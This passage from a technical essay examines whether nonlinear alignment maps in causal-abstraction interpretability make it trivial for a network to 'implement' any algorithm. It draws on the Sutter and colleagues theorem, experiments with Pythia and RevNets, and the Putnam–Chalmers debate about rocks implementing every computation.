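and output 1 if $|u|>\tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise. (Later units can compute $|u|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$.) The four inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) produce the hidden states $(0,0)$, $(-1,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$. The network evidently works by checking whether the two digits differ, and it ignores $v$.

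We'll nevertheless align it with an algorithm that computes OR and NAND and combines them with AND. There are two latent blocks, one for OR and one for NAND. We number the inputs from 1 to 4 in the order above and give each input its number in both blocks, so the hidden state for (0,1), for example, has the code $\langle 2,2\rangle$. An interchange intervention can combine any number in the OR block with any number in the NAND block, which makes 16 code pairs. The table shows the output the algorithm requires for each pair.

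| Input whose code is in the OR block | NAND block: (0,0) | NAND block: (0,1) | NAND block: (1,0) | NAND block: (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, real state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1, real state | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1, real state | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, real state |

Four pairs belong to real inputs, and the network already gives the right output for those. The other 12 arise only under intervention. We map the seven that require output 1 to the unused hidden states $(1,2),(1,3),\dots,(1,8)$, where $|u|=1$, and the five that require output 0 to $(0,3),\dots,(0,7)$, where $u=0$.

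With base (0,0) and source (1,1), copying the OR block changes OR to 1 in the algorithm and leaves NAND at 1, so the output should be 1. In the network, the new code is $\langle 4,1\rangle$. If we assigned states row by row, this code stands for the hidden state $(1,6)$, and the network outputs 1. It does so because we chose a state with $|u|=1$. The match is therefore not evidence for the hypothesis about OR and NAND, even though the network outputs 0 on both the base and the source and only that hypothesis seemed to predict a 1. The other interventions work in the same way, and IIA is 1 for both variables.

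Any other algorithm for XOR with two such variables would also have an IIA of 1. For example, if the variables are "only $x_1$ is 1" and "only $x_2$ is 1", and the algorithm combines them with OR, five of the 12 pairs require output 1 and seven require output 0. The map sends these pairs to different states, and IIA is again 1.

No linear map with one coordinate per variable can do this for OR and NAND. Under a linear map, copying the OR block from (0,0) into the run on (1,0) changes $u$ from $1$ to $1-k$ for some number $k$. Copying it from (1,1) into the run on (0,1) changes $u$ from $-1$ to $-1+k$, because the two pairs of hidden states differ by the same vector with opposite signs. Both interventions therefore give the same $|u|$, and so the same network output. But the algorithm requires an output of 0 in the run on (1,0), where OR has become 0, and 1 in the run on (0,1), where OR and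 NAND are both 1. Requiring the map to be smooth instead of linear would not rule out such a fit, because in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible map can carry any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size.

The example satisfies four of the five assumptions. There are four inputs, they have four distinct hidden states, both outputs are reachable, and the network is correct. It fails the fourth assumption, which requires a spare coordinate in each hidden layer, because the two variables occupy both coordinates. The formal proof therefore doesn't cover the example. The construction still works because the algorithm's output depends only on OR and NAND. If the algorithm had OR as its only variable and computed the rest directly from the inputs, the second block would have to keep the base input, and so would serve as the spare.

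We can meet the assumption exactly by adding a third hidden unit that doesn't affect the output, and storing the input's index in a third coordinate that interventions never change. This gives 64 possible codes. Four are real, and of the other 60, 34 require output 1 and 26 require output 0. The layer has enough unused states for all 60.

### Do networks keep their inputs apart?

Injectivity is the most important assumption. If a network merges two inputs into the same representation, no alignment map can separate them, so the test can still reject an algorithm that needs to distinguish them. For example, the handwritten network for the equality task merges (0,0,0,0) with (1,1,0,0), so the algorithm that compares $x_1$ with $x_3$ fails under every alignment map.

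The theorem requires a transformer's states to be distinct only for actual inputs. At each layer, the state consists of one vector per token (a word or part of a word). Some components give the same result for different vectors. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size. Even so, Sutter and colleagues prove in an appendix that different inputs almost surely produce different states in a transformer with random weights. If two different states enter a component and all of its weights except one are fixed, the resulting states can coincide only if the remaining weight equals one particular number. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equalling that number. There are only countably many pairs of states, so the probability that any pair coincides is also zero.

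This argument doesn't apply after training, because the weights are no longer independent random draws. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) solved this problem for transformers that generate text. They consider the distance between two prompts' final states at the last token as a function of the weights. If the network's components are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For any two different prompts, they construct weights that make the distance nonzero, so the function can't be zero for all weights. They then show that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of ending in the set with no volume after any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. If the final states at the last token differ,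 the states of every earlier layer must also differ, as the theorem of Sutter and colleagues requires.

The result assumes that prompts have a maximum length and that the activation function is smooth, such as GELU or tanh, which excludes ReLU. It also allows for deliberate exceptions. For example, if someone gives two tokens identical embeddings (their initial vectors), swapping one for the other changes nothing in any layer.

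Searches for collisions, where different inputs produce the same hidden state, agree with the theory. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six language models and found no two identical. They also appended every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the most similar states and again found no collision. No theorem guarantees injectivity for the small ReLU network that Sutter and colleagues trained on a real-valued version of the equality task, but they found no identical hidden states among 1,280,000 random inputs, in ten repetitions.

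Nikolaou and colleagues consider injectivity useful for interpretability, because if a decoder fails to find some information in the last token's state, the failure can't be due to the information being missing. But injectivity also makes it harder to identify which algorithm a transformer implements. A transformer that preserves its whole input preserves everything that any candidate algorithm could need, so missing information can't stop an unrestricted map from fitting any of them.

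### Finite precision

The proofs about transformers assume that activations are real numbers, but computers store them with a limited number of digits. If a layer has 1,024 units per token and stores each in 16 bits, one token's state can take at most $2^{16{,}384}$ values. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more 1,050-token prompts than that, so some of these prompts must share a last-token state. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues avoids this limit because it uses the states of all tokens in a layer. But its proof encodes the identity of the input in a single coordinate, and a 16-bit coordinate can distinguish at most 65,536 inputs.

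These limits rarely matter in practice. Researchers test a finite set of inputs, often a few thousand, and use blocks of many coordinates. Only the states of those inputs have to remain distinct, and coarse rounding seldom merges them. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they stored the weights of several models in 8 or even 4 bits. Rounding the activations is a harsher test. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions with 8-bit activations and a modest number with 4-bit ones, mostly in deeper layers.

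### Outputs, depth and correctness

Some language models may violate the assumption that every output is reachable. A language model's last step multiplies the final state $h$ by one vector $w_y$ per token, and the token with the largest product $w_y\cdot h$ is the most probable. Vocabularies are usually much larger than the number of units in the state, so some tokens may not be the most probable for any $h$. For example, suppose the state has one dimension and three tokens have $w=-1$, $0$ and $1$. The token with $w=1$ is the most probable if $h$ is positive, and the one with $w=-1$ is if $h$ is negative. At $h=0$ all three tie, so the token with $w=0$ is never more probable than both others. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the softmax bottleneck and cite Grivas and colleagues (2022), who found that such unreachable tokens are possible in theory but rare in practice.

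The bottleneck is even less of a problem for the theorem than this suggests. The proof only requires that the network can produce, from every layer, the outputs that the algorithm gives under some intervention. If such an output is also the correct answer to an ordinary input, the network produces it from every layer by processing that input, barring ties. The proof needs a separate assumption only for outputs that occur under intervention and never otherwise. The XOR example has no such outputs, and neither does any yes-or-no task in which both answers occur.

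The assumption about order limits which algorithms qualify. An algorithm that needs four intermediate steps in sequence can't fit into a network with three hidden layers, and an algorithm with many variables may need more units than the network has. "Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm small enough to fit in the network. Modern networks are far larger than the algorithms people propose for them, so this excludes few serious candidates.

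Correctness matters because an alignment map has no effect until someone intervenes. If the network gives a wrong answer on some input, it also gives that answer when the input serves as both base and source, and IIA falls below 1. But the loss can be tiny. With $n$ inputs there are $n^2$ pairs of base and source, and only $n$ of them use the same input twice. For every other pair the construction is free to choose a state with the required output. A network that answers every single input wrongly can therefore still reach an IIA of

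$$\frac{n^2-n}{n^2}=1-\frac1n,$$

which is 0.999 for a thousand inputs. So it is less surprising than it may seem that Sutter and colleagues also obtained high scores from untrained networks when they learned nonlinear maps by gradient descent.

### Finding the map

The theorem guarantees that a map exists that is correct on all inputs, including untested ones, but not that anyone can find it from a limited sample. The construction gives each input an arbitrary number, so the numbers of the first thousand inputs don't help predict the next one. A map built this way from a sample would have to treat new inputs arbitrarily. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

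For one variable and $n$ inputs, the map also has to assign a state separately to each of $n^2-n$ new codes, which is 999,000 for a thousand inputs. A map with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent all these assignments. Sutter and colleagues had this difficulty when they tried to align their equality network with an algorithm whose only variable is a copy of the first object. Their nonlinear map reached an IIA above 0.99 on a training set of 1,000 samples. With 1,280,000 training samples, its IIA never exceeded 0.55, even on those samples.

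They suggest that the map lacked the capacity to separate states that are very close together. In the network's third layer, the closest states they found were about 0.0003 apart, but states that led to different answers were never closer than about 0.09. The network gave nearly identical states to inputs that share an answer, so a map to an algorithm that uses the first object has to separate those states. The theorem still holds, because it only requires the states to differ, but such small differences limit what a trained map can do.

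High IIA on inputs that were not used to train the map is therefore stronger evidence than the existence of a perfect map. The more these inputs differ from the training inputs, the stronger the evidence. For example, a map for an untrained language model did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were also new.

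## Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

A proof that an alignment map exists doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore used DAS to train alignment maps of increasing complexity and scored them on interventions held out from training. Some of the highest scores came from networks with random weights, which suggests that the theorem matters in practice, because gradient descent can find high-scoring maps even when a network hasn't learned the task.

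### Three kinds of map

The simplest map is the identity, $\phi(h)=h$, which assigns each variable a group of individual units. A greedy search builds the groups by adding one unit at a time to each, always choosing the units that lower the loss most. The second kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues call linear, multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, as in the original version of DAS.

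The third kind is a reversible residual network, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits the coordinates into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$a'=a+F(b),\qquad b'=b+G(a'),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. To undo the layer, one computes $b=b'-G(a')$ and then $a=a'-F(b)$. This works whatever $F$ and $G$ are, so a RevNet can be very complicated and still be invertible. Two settings control its complexity: the number of layers and the hidden size, which is the width of $F$ and $G$. The experiments used between one and ten layers.

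### The equality task

In this version of hierarchical equality, each of the four objects is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The network has three hidden layers of 16 units and answers more than 99% of inputs correctly. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms:

- The first computes both relations, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and compares them.
- The second computes only $E_1$ and does the rest in one step.
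- The third copies $x_1$ into a variable and computes the answer from the copy and the other three objects.

Each map was trained on 1,280,000 interventions and tested on 10,000 others, and the best of ten runs was highlighted. The best run is the right one for judging whether a good map can be learned at all, but it overstates how often a researcher would find one.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for the first two algorithms was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as in the original DAS experiments by Geiger, Wu and colleagues. A researcher would naturally conclude that the network represents the two relations in the earlier layers and has largely combined them into an answer by the third.

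The distances between hidden states support this reading, since the third layer separates answers much more clearly than the relations behind them. From the first layer to the third, the smallest distance between states with different answers grew from about 0.024 to 0.089. The smallest distance between states that differ in at least one of the two relations grew only from about 0.011 to 0.015.

With a ten-layer RevNet, the drop disappeared and IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. The third layer still contains traces of both relations, and a flexible map can amplify them whether or not later layers use them. So the more powerful map no longer showed where in the network the relations matter, which the linear maps had apparently got right.

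The third algorithm stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, which is what a useless map would score if base and source are independent samples. Two random lists of real numbers almost never match, so after the algorithm copies $x_1$ from the source, its first pair always differs. It then outputs "yes" exactly when the base's second pair also differs. A network unaffected by the intervention would give the same answer whenever the base's first pair already differed, which is half the time.

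To score higher, a map would have to separate the almost identical states that the network produces for inputs with different $x_1$ but the same answer. Sutter and colleagues think their RevNet was too small to do this. They found some alignment with this algorithm during the first half of training, especially in the third layer, but it faded in the second half. The low score therefore reflects the map's limits as well as the network's properties, and a larger RevNet might have fitted this algorithm too.

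### Networks with random weights

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps for the same network at different points in its training, including before the first step. When the network's weights were still random, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm with both relations. This was the best of five runs, in the first layer, with eight coordinates per variable. As training progressed, simpler maps also reached high scores. For a one-layer RevNet on the trained network, IIA rose with the hidden size and the number of coordinates per variable.

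An untrained network hasn't learned to compare objects, so most of the comparing must happen in the map, as it does in the proof of the theorem. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and have some activations that lead to each answer.

### Two algorithms when the right one is known

An untrained network doesn't implement any sensible algorithm for the task, so a high score there is plainly a false positive. Another experiment asks whether a powerful map can also pick the wrong algorithm in a network that does implement one. The task has three pairs of objects. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be 1 if the first, second and third pair, respectively, are equal. The correct answer is

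$$(A\wedge B)\vee(B\wedge C)=B\wedge(A\vee C).$$

Each side of the equation corresponds to an algorithm. And-Or-And computes $P=A\wedge B$ and $Q=B\wedge C$, and outputs $P\vee Q$. And-Or computes $B$ and $R=A\vee C$, and outputs $B\wedge R$.

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use And-Or-And and another to use And-Or. They followed the method of *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, which adjusts a network's weights until interventions on fixed groups of units have the effects that a chosen algorithm predicts. The algorithm's variables were in the second layer. With identity and linear maps, the algorithm each network had learned scored perfectly in that layer, while the rival scored about 0.75 in the And-Or-And network and about 0.65 in the And-Or network. With a ten-layer RevNet, the two algorithms scored almost the same in the And-Or-And network, and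 both scored perfectly in the And-Or network.

The And-Or-And network shows how odd that result is. Suppose one base has $(A,B,C)=(1,0,0)$ and another has $(0,1,0)$. Both have $P=Q=0$, so the later layers, which respond only to $P$ and $Q$, respond the same way to both. But $R$ is 1 for the first base and 0 for the second. If we copy $B=1$ from some source, And-Or requires the output 1 for the first base and 0 for the second. A map can only produce these two outputs by using traces of $A$ and $C$ that the later layers ignore to set activations that lead to the required answers. The map has added a dependence on $R$ that the network's own computation lacks.

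This is good evidence against the RevNet, but weaker evidence in favour of linear maps. The training method put each variable into its own group of units, so even the identity map was correct by design. The experiment doesn't show how well linear maps would work if a network encoded its variables nonlinearly.

### Language models

The remaining experiments use Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. The task is indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB, where the first person named is also the giver, and the first name for ABBA. Only the first tokens of the two names count as possible outputs, so a network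 only has to rank one name above the other.

Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They intervened in a middle layer and assigned half of the coordinates to the variable. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes by using a RevNet. The alignment was perfect at every size when the weights were random.

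For the two smaller models, training lowered IIA. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' hidden states bunch together in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the RevNet to extract the information it needs. Whatever the cause, a measure of how well a network implements an algorithm for this task shouldn't score an untrained network higher than the same network trained on a large amount of text.

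The 410-million-parameter model began to get the task right at around training step 3,000. The results for its snapshots depended on the complexity of the map:

| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Roughly follows the model's accuracy, and is close to perfect only at the end |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| RevNet with 4 layers | High from the start, with a dip at step 1,000 |
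| RevNet with 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every snapshot, including random weights |

The dip at step 1,000 may have occurred because the model was then relying mostly on word frequency and ignoring context. Overall, the map needs less complexity as the model improves. This suggests that training organises the relevant information, even though the score of an eight-layer RevNet barely reflects this.

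The maps weren't always easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard remark that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to identify suitable interventions, even though they knew from the theorem that these existed. Training on the two smaller models converged only with higher numerical precision and a larger learning rate. This difficulty may not reliably protect researchers from false positives, because the result can depend on how long they train. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. Two passes through a million interventions in batches of 256 take about 7,800 steps, so a researcher who stopped at step 6,000 would have reported a failure.

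But this kind of difficulty offers little protection, because it also affects networks that can do the task. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model that started from different random weights. One version learned the task, but they couldn't align it with the algorithm even with a complex map. They suspect they hadn't tuned the map's training well enough. Low IIA may therefore mean only that the optimisation failed.

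### The non-linear representation dilemma

A high score supports the claim that a network implements an algorithm only if the score would probably have been lower had the claim been false. Scores from an eight-layer RevNet don't meet this condition on the name task, since they are almost perfect whether the model can do the task or is untrained. These scores were measured on new interventions, so memorisation of the training interventions alone can't explain them, although the map for an untrained model failed when the names were also new. Sutter and colleagues leave open why the maps generalise as far as they do.

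Returning to linear maps is the obvious response, because they followed the competence of the 410-million-parameter model much more closely. Sutter and colleagues say that this may incline one towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot formally justify the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes achieved a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task themselves.

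A map that scores badly on networks that can't perform the task may still fail to find the right algorithm in networks that can. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, for example, a linear map may miss it, leading researchers to reject an algorithm that the network uses. Researchers can't easily use causal abstraction to find out how networks encode their variables, because they have to assume something about the encoding when they choose the family of maps.

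Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Requiring the maps to be linear relies on a possibly false assumption about how networks encode information. Dropping that requirement leaves "no principled way to balance the inherent trade-off" between the maps' complexity and their accuracy. Researchers who used probes faced the same choice and never settled on an answer.

Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing which maps to allow case by case. Researchers with reason to believe that a network encodes the relevant variables linearly may use only linear maps, while others have to examine how accuracy changes with the map's complexity. The belief in linearity needs evidence other than the IIA of a linear map.

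## The earlier argument that every physical system implements every computation

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained an alignment map, when they asked what it takes for a physical object, such as a brain, to run a program. A simple answer is that some mapping must match the object's states to the program's states. *Computation, implementation, cognition* (Shagrir, 2012) credits Hilary Putnam and John Searle with the claim that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. If they are right, anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough for having a mind must accept that a rock has a mind.

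### Putnam's construction

Putnam gave his proof in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite automata, which have a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state. The simplest kind takes no input, so its first state determines the whole run. Chalmers (1996) quotes the proof at length in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The proof runs as follows.

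1. Assume that the object, say a rock, is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam argues for this on the grounds that radiation from natural clocks constantly reaches it.
2. Divide the period from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes. Let $s_i$ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in minute $i$. By the first step, no two of these sets overlap.
3. Choose an automaton, for example one that alternates between states $A$ and $B$. Its run over seven steps is $ABABABA$.
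4. Let $a$ be the union of $s_1,s_3,s_5,s_7$ and $b$ the union of $s_2,s_4,s_6$. Map $a$ to $A$ and $b$ to $B$.
5. The rock now passes through $a,b,a,b,a,b,a$, as the automaton requires. Putnam argues that being in one state also causes the rock to enter the next.

For an automaton with a different run $q_1,\dots,q_n$, only the labels change. The physical counterpart of a state $q$ is

$$f^{-1}(q)=\bigcup_{i:\,q_i=q}s_i.$$

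The rock supplies only distinct states, and the mapping contains the entire run of the computation. Sutter and colleagues use hidden states in the same way when they number them and use a rule to look up the value each variable should have.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. He repeated the claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He thought that adding causal restrictions to the definition of computation could probably block this result but would not help, because in his view an object has computational structure only relative to an observer who assigns it.

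### What Chalmers requires of an implementation

Chalmers objects that an automaton's rule covers what would happen as well as what did happen. If the rock implements the rule $A\to B$, then it must go into $b$ whenever it is in $a$, however it got there. He doesn't rely on the objection that $a$ and $b$ are unnatural states made up of unrelated pieces, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

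This requirement blocks the fifth step. To derive the next state, Putnam uses the rock's current state and the influence of its surroundings over the next minute. Had the surroundings been slightly different, the rock might have entered a different state, so the transition isn't reliable. The requirement also blocks the fourth step for most automata. If the rule includes $C\to D$ but the run never reaches $C$, then no physical state is labelled $C$, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that part of the rule. Putnam has matched only a trace, the sequence of states on a single run. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) later defended only this weaker claim, that every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite period.

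Chalmers then repairs the proof by assuming only that the object contains a clock and a dial. The clock goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, which makes the transitions reliable. The dial stays in whatever position someone puts it. If the run with the dial at position 1 misses some of the automaton's states, we can use the run with the dial at position 2 to supply them, and so on. Every object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without input. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind, since each of their states has only one possible successor.

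When an automaton takes inputs, its next state depends on them, so a clock, which runs the same way whatever the input, is no longer enough. For this case Putnam claimed only that any object with the right relation between inputs and outputs implements the automaton. His proof again covers only the inputs that actually occur. Chalmers offers another repair, which is to suppose that the object keeps a record of every input it has received. We can then label each record with the state the automaton would be in after those inputs.

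For example, a device might write down a sequence of 0s and 1s and always output 0. Two automata might also always output 0, with one tracking whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd and the other tracking the latest digit, starting at 0.

| Record in the device | State of the first automaton | State of the second automaton |
|---|---|---|
| empty | even | 0 |
| 1 | odd | 1 |
| 1, 0 | odd | 0 |
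| 1, 1 | even | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | even | 0 |

Each new digit takes the device to a record with the right label in both columns, and this would hold for any sequence of digits. So the device implements both automata, including their counterfactual behavior, although it never counts anything. In a more striking case from Chalmers, a device that always outputs 0 implements an automaton that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs 0 regardless. He calls the result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

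His solution is to use a different kind of automaton, the combinatorial state automaton. Its state is a list of components, $[S^1,\dots,S^n]$, and its rule gives the next value of each. An object implements it only if each component corresponds to a separate physical region and the rule holds for every combination of the regions' states. These requirements block the labelling of total states, which all the earlier constructions relied on.

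Suppose an automaton has two components, $X$ and $Y$, and the next value of $X$ is 1 exactly when the current values of $X$ and $Y$ differ. Suppose also that one physical region stands for $X$, a second stands for $Y$, and each keeps its own record of the inputs. If we put the second region into a state that stands for the other value of $Y$, the next value of $X$ should change. But the first region's next state depends only on its own record, so the region goes into the same state as before, and one state can't stand for both values of $X$.

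A false implementation is still possible if each region records the full state of all the regions at every step. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about $5\times10^{47}$ times as long as at the start. No realistic object could hold records that long. Chalmers still thinks a correct definition should exclude even such impossible objects, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition. He leaves the details open.

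### Why a network can pass where a rock fails

Networks easily meet most of these requirements. The weights determine what follows from any hidden state, so the transitions are reliable. In the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, agreement must also hold for every input and a large class of interventions, which is far more than a single trace. The theorem resembles Chalmers's result about recorded inputs more than Putnam's original claim about rocks. A network that gives each input its own hidden state in effect records the input, and a network that solves the task has the right outputs.

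The difference lies in the last requirement. A researcher can change one variable's block of coordinates without changing the others, but each coordinate may depend on every unit in the layer, so the blocks needn't be separate regions of the network. Chalmers warned about this freedom, pointing out that if any function of an object's total state can serve as a component, a combinatorial automaton is no harder to implement than an ordinary one.

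Mapping variables to separate regions determines which physical state each combination of values corresponds to. Suppose $X$ corresponds to units 1 and 2, and $Y$ to units 3 and 4. Taking $X$ from one run and $Y$ from another gives one definite set of activations, and the weights then determine the output. Under an unrestricted map, whoever constructs the map chooses which activations the combination corresponds to, and the theorem's proof depends on that freedom. The proof also avoids the explosion in size that Chalmers described, because a network has a fixed number of layers and a single real number can store a record of any length.

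Fixing the variables in advance can make a great deal of difference. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small networks of noisy units, one whose units feed back into each other and one that is a simple chain. Their outputs two steps after the input have exactly the same probabilities, so no number of trials that use only inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit as well distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. Putnam's claim that the right behaviour is enough therefore fails once the units count as the variables.

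But researchers can't simply go back to requiring separate units, because that would again rule out the right algorithm for the AND network with rotated inputs. Chalmers suspected that his requirement was too strict. A computer with virtual memory, for instance, may store the same variable in different places at different times.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, and they concede its main point. They are also inclined to accept that, as a consequence of a minimal definition of implementation, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. They adopt a view of causal explanation on which explaining something means showing how one could change it and answering questions about what would happen if things were different. An alignment map does this for any algorithm it fits,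 because for each intervention on the algorithm it supplies an intervention on the network with the predicted effect, and changes to one variable leave the others unchanged.

They compare the theorem to results that researchers usually welcome, such as Conant and Ashby's (1970) theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. With such theorems, researchers also infer internal structure from successful behaviour, without restricting the mapping that reveals it.

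One of their examples shows how much this concession allows. It is a circuit for the hierarchical equality task with two internal variables:

$$D_1=[x_1=x_2],\qquad D_2=\big[[x_1=x_2]=[x_3=x_4]\big],\qquad C=D_2.$$

The circuit computes the whole answer in $D_2$, and nothing depends on $D_1$. The standard algorithm instead has one variable for each pair and compares these variables, $E_1$ and $E_2$. The invertible map $E_1=D_1$, $E_2=[D_1=D_2]$ translates between the circuit's variables and the algorithm's.

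For the base (0,0,1,1), $D_1=D_2=1$ and $E_1=E_2=1$. Copying $E_1=0$ from a source such as (1,0,0,0) gives $E_1=0$ and $E_2=1$, which translate back into $D_1=0$ and $D_2=0$, so the circuit outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts. The same holds for every other base and source, so IIA is 1 for both variables. But the intervention overwrites $D_2$, which is the answer itself, and the translation makes the final comparison of $E_1$ with $E_2$, which the circuit never makes.

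Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people would deny that this circuit implements the algorithm. They think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, and that a true claim about implementation may explain very little. Requiring separate regions would exclude the circuit, because $E_2$ depends on both $D_1$ and $D_2$, but for the same reason it would also exclude the rotated network for AND.

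### Representation as a restriction on maps

The concession affects claims about what a network represents. Many philosophers hold that an internal state gets its meaning from its causal role. On that view, a part of a network that plays the role of $E_2$ represents whether the second pair is equal. A network that implements every algorithm would then represent whatever any of those algorithms has a variable for. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore treat which maps to admit and what counts as a representation as closely connected questions.

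One option is to admit only maps whose blocks correspond to genuine representations. This requires a way to identify representations independently of their role in the algorithm, since otherwise the algorithm would determine the very representations that are supposed to determine which algorithm is correct. Several philosophers have proposed ways to do this. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't adopt any of them, and they note that any such restriction on maps has to rest on something beyond control and answers to what-if questions. They say the same of the proposal to admit only "natural" maps.

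Representation also raises a problem for the idea that the best-fitting algorithm is the right one. Suppose a network solves the equality task except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm with this exception written into its definition of $E_2$ fits the network perfectly, and by that definition the network makes no mistake. If we want to say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest possible reasons for this preference, for example that simpler algorithms tend to be better for prediction, or that the larger system treats the response as something to correct.

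### Generalisation and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard start their own answer from what people want explanations for. They find it hard to see what more than a perfect abstraction someone could demand if they cared only about one exactly specified behaviour of one network at one time. But researchers observe only a sample of a network's behaviour and want to predict the rest, and they may also want to predict how the network will behave after further training. Tasks are also usually open-ended, so nobody can list all their instances in advance.

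Suppose a child can do the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the explanation is that she computes $E_1$ and $E_2$ and compares them, and she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to do the task with a pair of arrows in place of the faces. This prediction depends on how she implements the algorithm, because whatever represents $E_2$ has to take the right value when she sees arrows. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect that it will when the algorithm's variables correspond to "vehicles native to how the system works", and see little hope of it when the mapping is foreign to the system.

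This does exclude some of the worst cases, such as the arbitrary numbering in the theorem's proof, which doesn't generalize to new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the required maps even with multi-layer reversible networks, but that was true mainly of the algorithm that copies the first object. A map for an untrained language model worked on new sentences with familiar names, so success on new inputs is informative only if those inputs differ enough from the training inputs.

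The circuit with $D_1$ and $D_2$ shows that new inputs may not be enough. Its translation is correct for all 16 inputs, so no further input of that kind can be evidence against the translation, but a change to the circuit can. Suppose further training alters $D_1$ so that it is always 1. If the circuit really compared $E_1$ with $E_2$, it would now answer "yes" whenever the second pair is equal. Its answers stay the same, because nothing depends on $D_1$. The translation is therefore good enough for predicting answers on the current task, but not for predicting the effects of further training.

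The reply of Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore leaves the triviality of implementation in place, but turns it into a question about which maps to allow. That question has a practical test, since a map can fail to predict, but the reply gives no way to recognise a suitable map beforehand. Knowing which encodings are native to a network requires already knowing something about how the network works, which is the difficulty Sutter and colleagues ran into. Geiger, Harding and Icard think linear maps can be partly justified in this way, but expect the appropriate restriction to vary between brains and artificial networks, and between sets of tasks.

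## Restricting the alignment map to linear functions

Most researchers avoid the theorem's result by allowing only linear alignment maps. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode the variables they use in linear subspaces of their activations (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts). The proof for unrestricted maps fails under this restriction, but whether the restriction is justified depends largely on whether the hypothesis is true.

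### Three assumptions about encoding

Sutter and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses about where a network keeps its variables. Each of them allows a different family of alignment maps.

| Hypothesis | Where a variable sits | Alignment maps |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged bases | In its own group of units | The identity, or a permutation that sorts units into groups |
| Linear representation | In a linear subspace | A rotation, or any invertible matrix |
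| Non-linear representation | In any coordinates at all | Any invertible function |

Each family contains the ones above it. The evidence for privileged bases is mostly indirect, though Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single unit in a language model can carry meaningful information. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that no grouping of units in the trained equality network matched the algorithm, so this network did need a change of coordinates.

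Rotations are slightly more restrictive than the hypothesis, because they keep all coordinates perpendicular. If a layer's state is $h = x_1(1,0)+x_2(1,1)$, the directions of the two variables are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation separates them exactly. An invertible matrix can separate them by computing $x_1 = h_1-h_2$ and $x_2 = h_2$.

### Why the proof fails for rotations

Under a linear map, an interchange intervention has a simple formula. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's states on the base and the source, the new state is

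$$h'=h_b+P(h_s-h_b),$$

where the matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that belongs to the variable's block and removes the rest.

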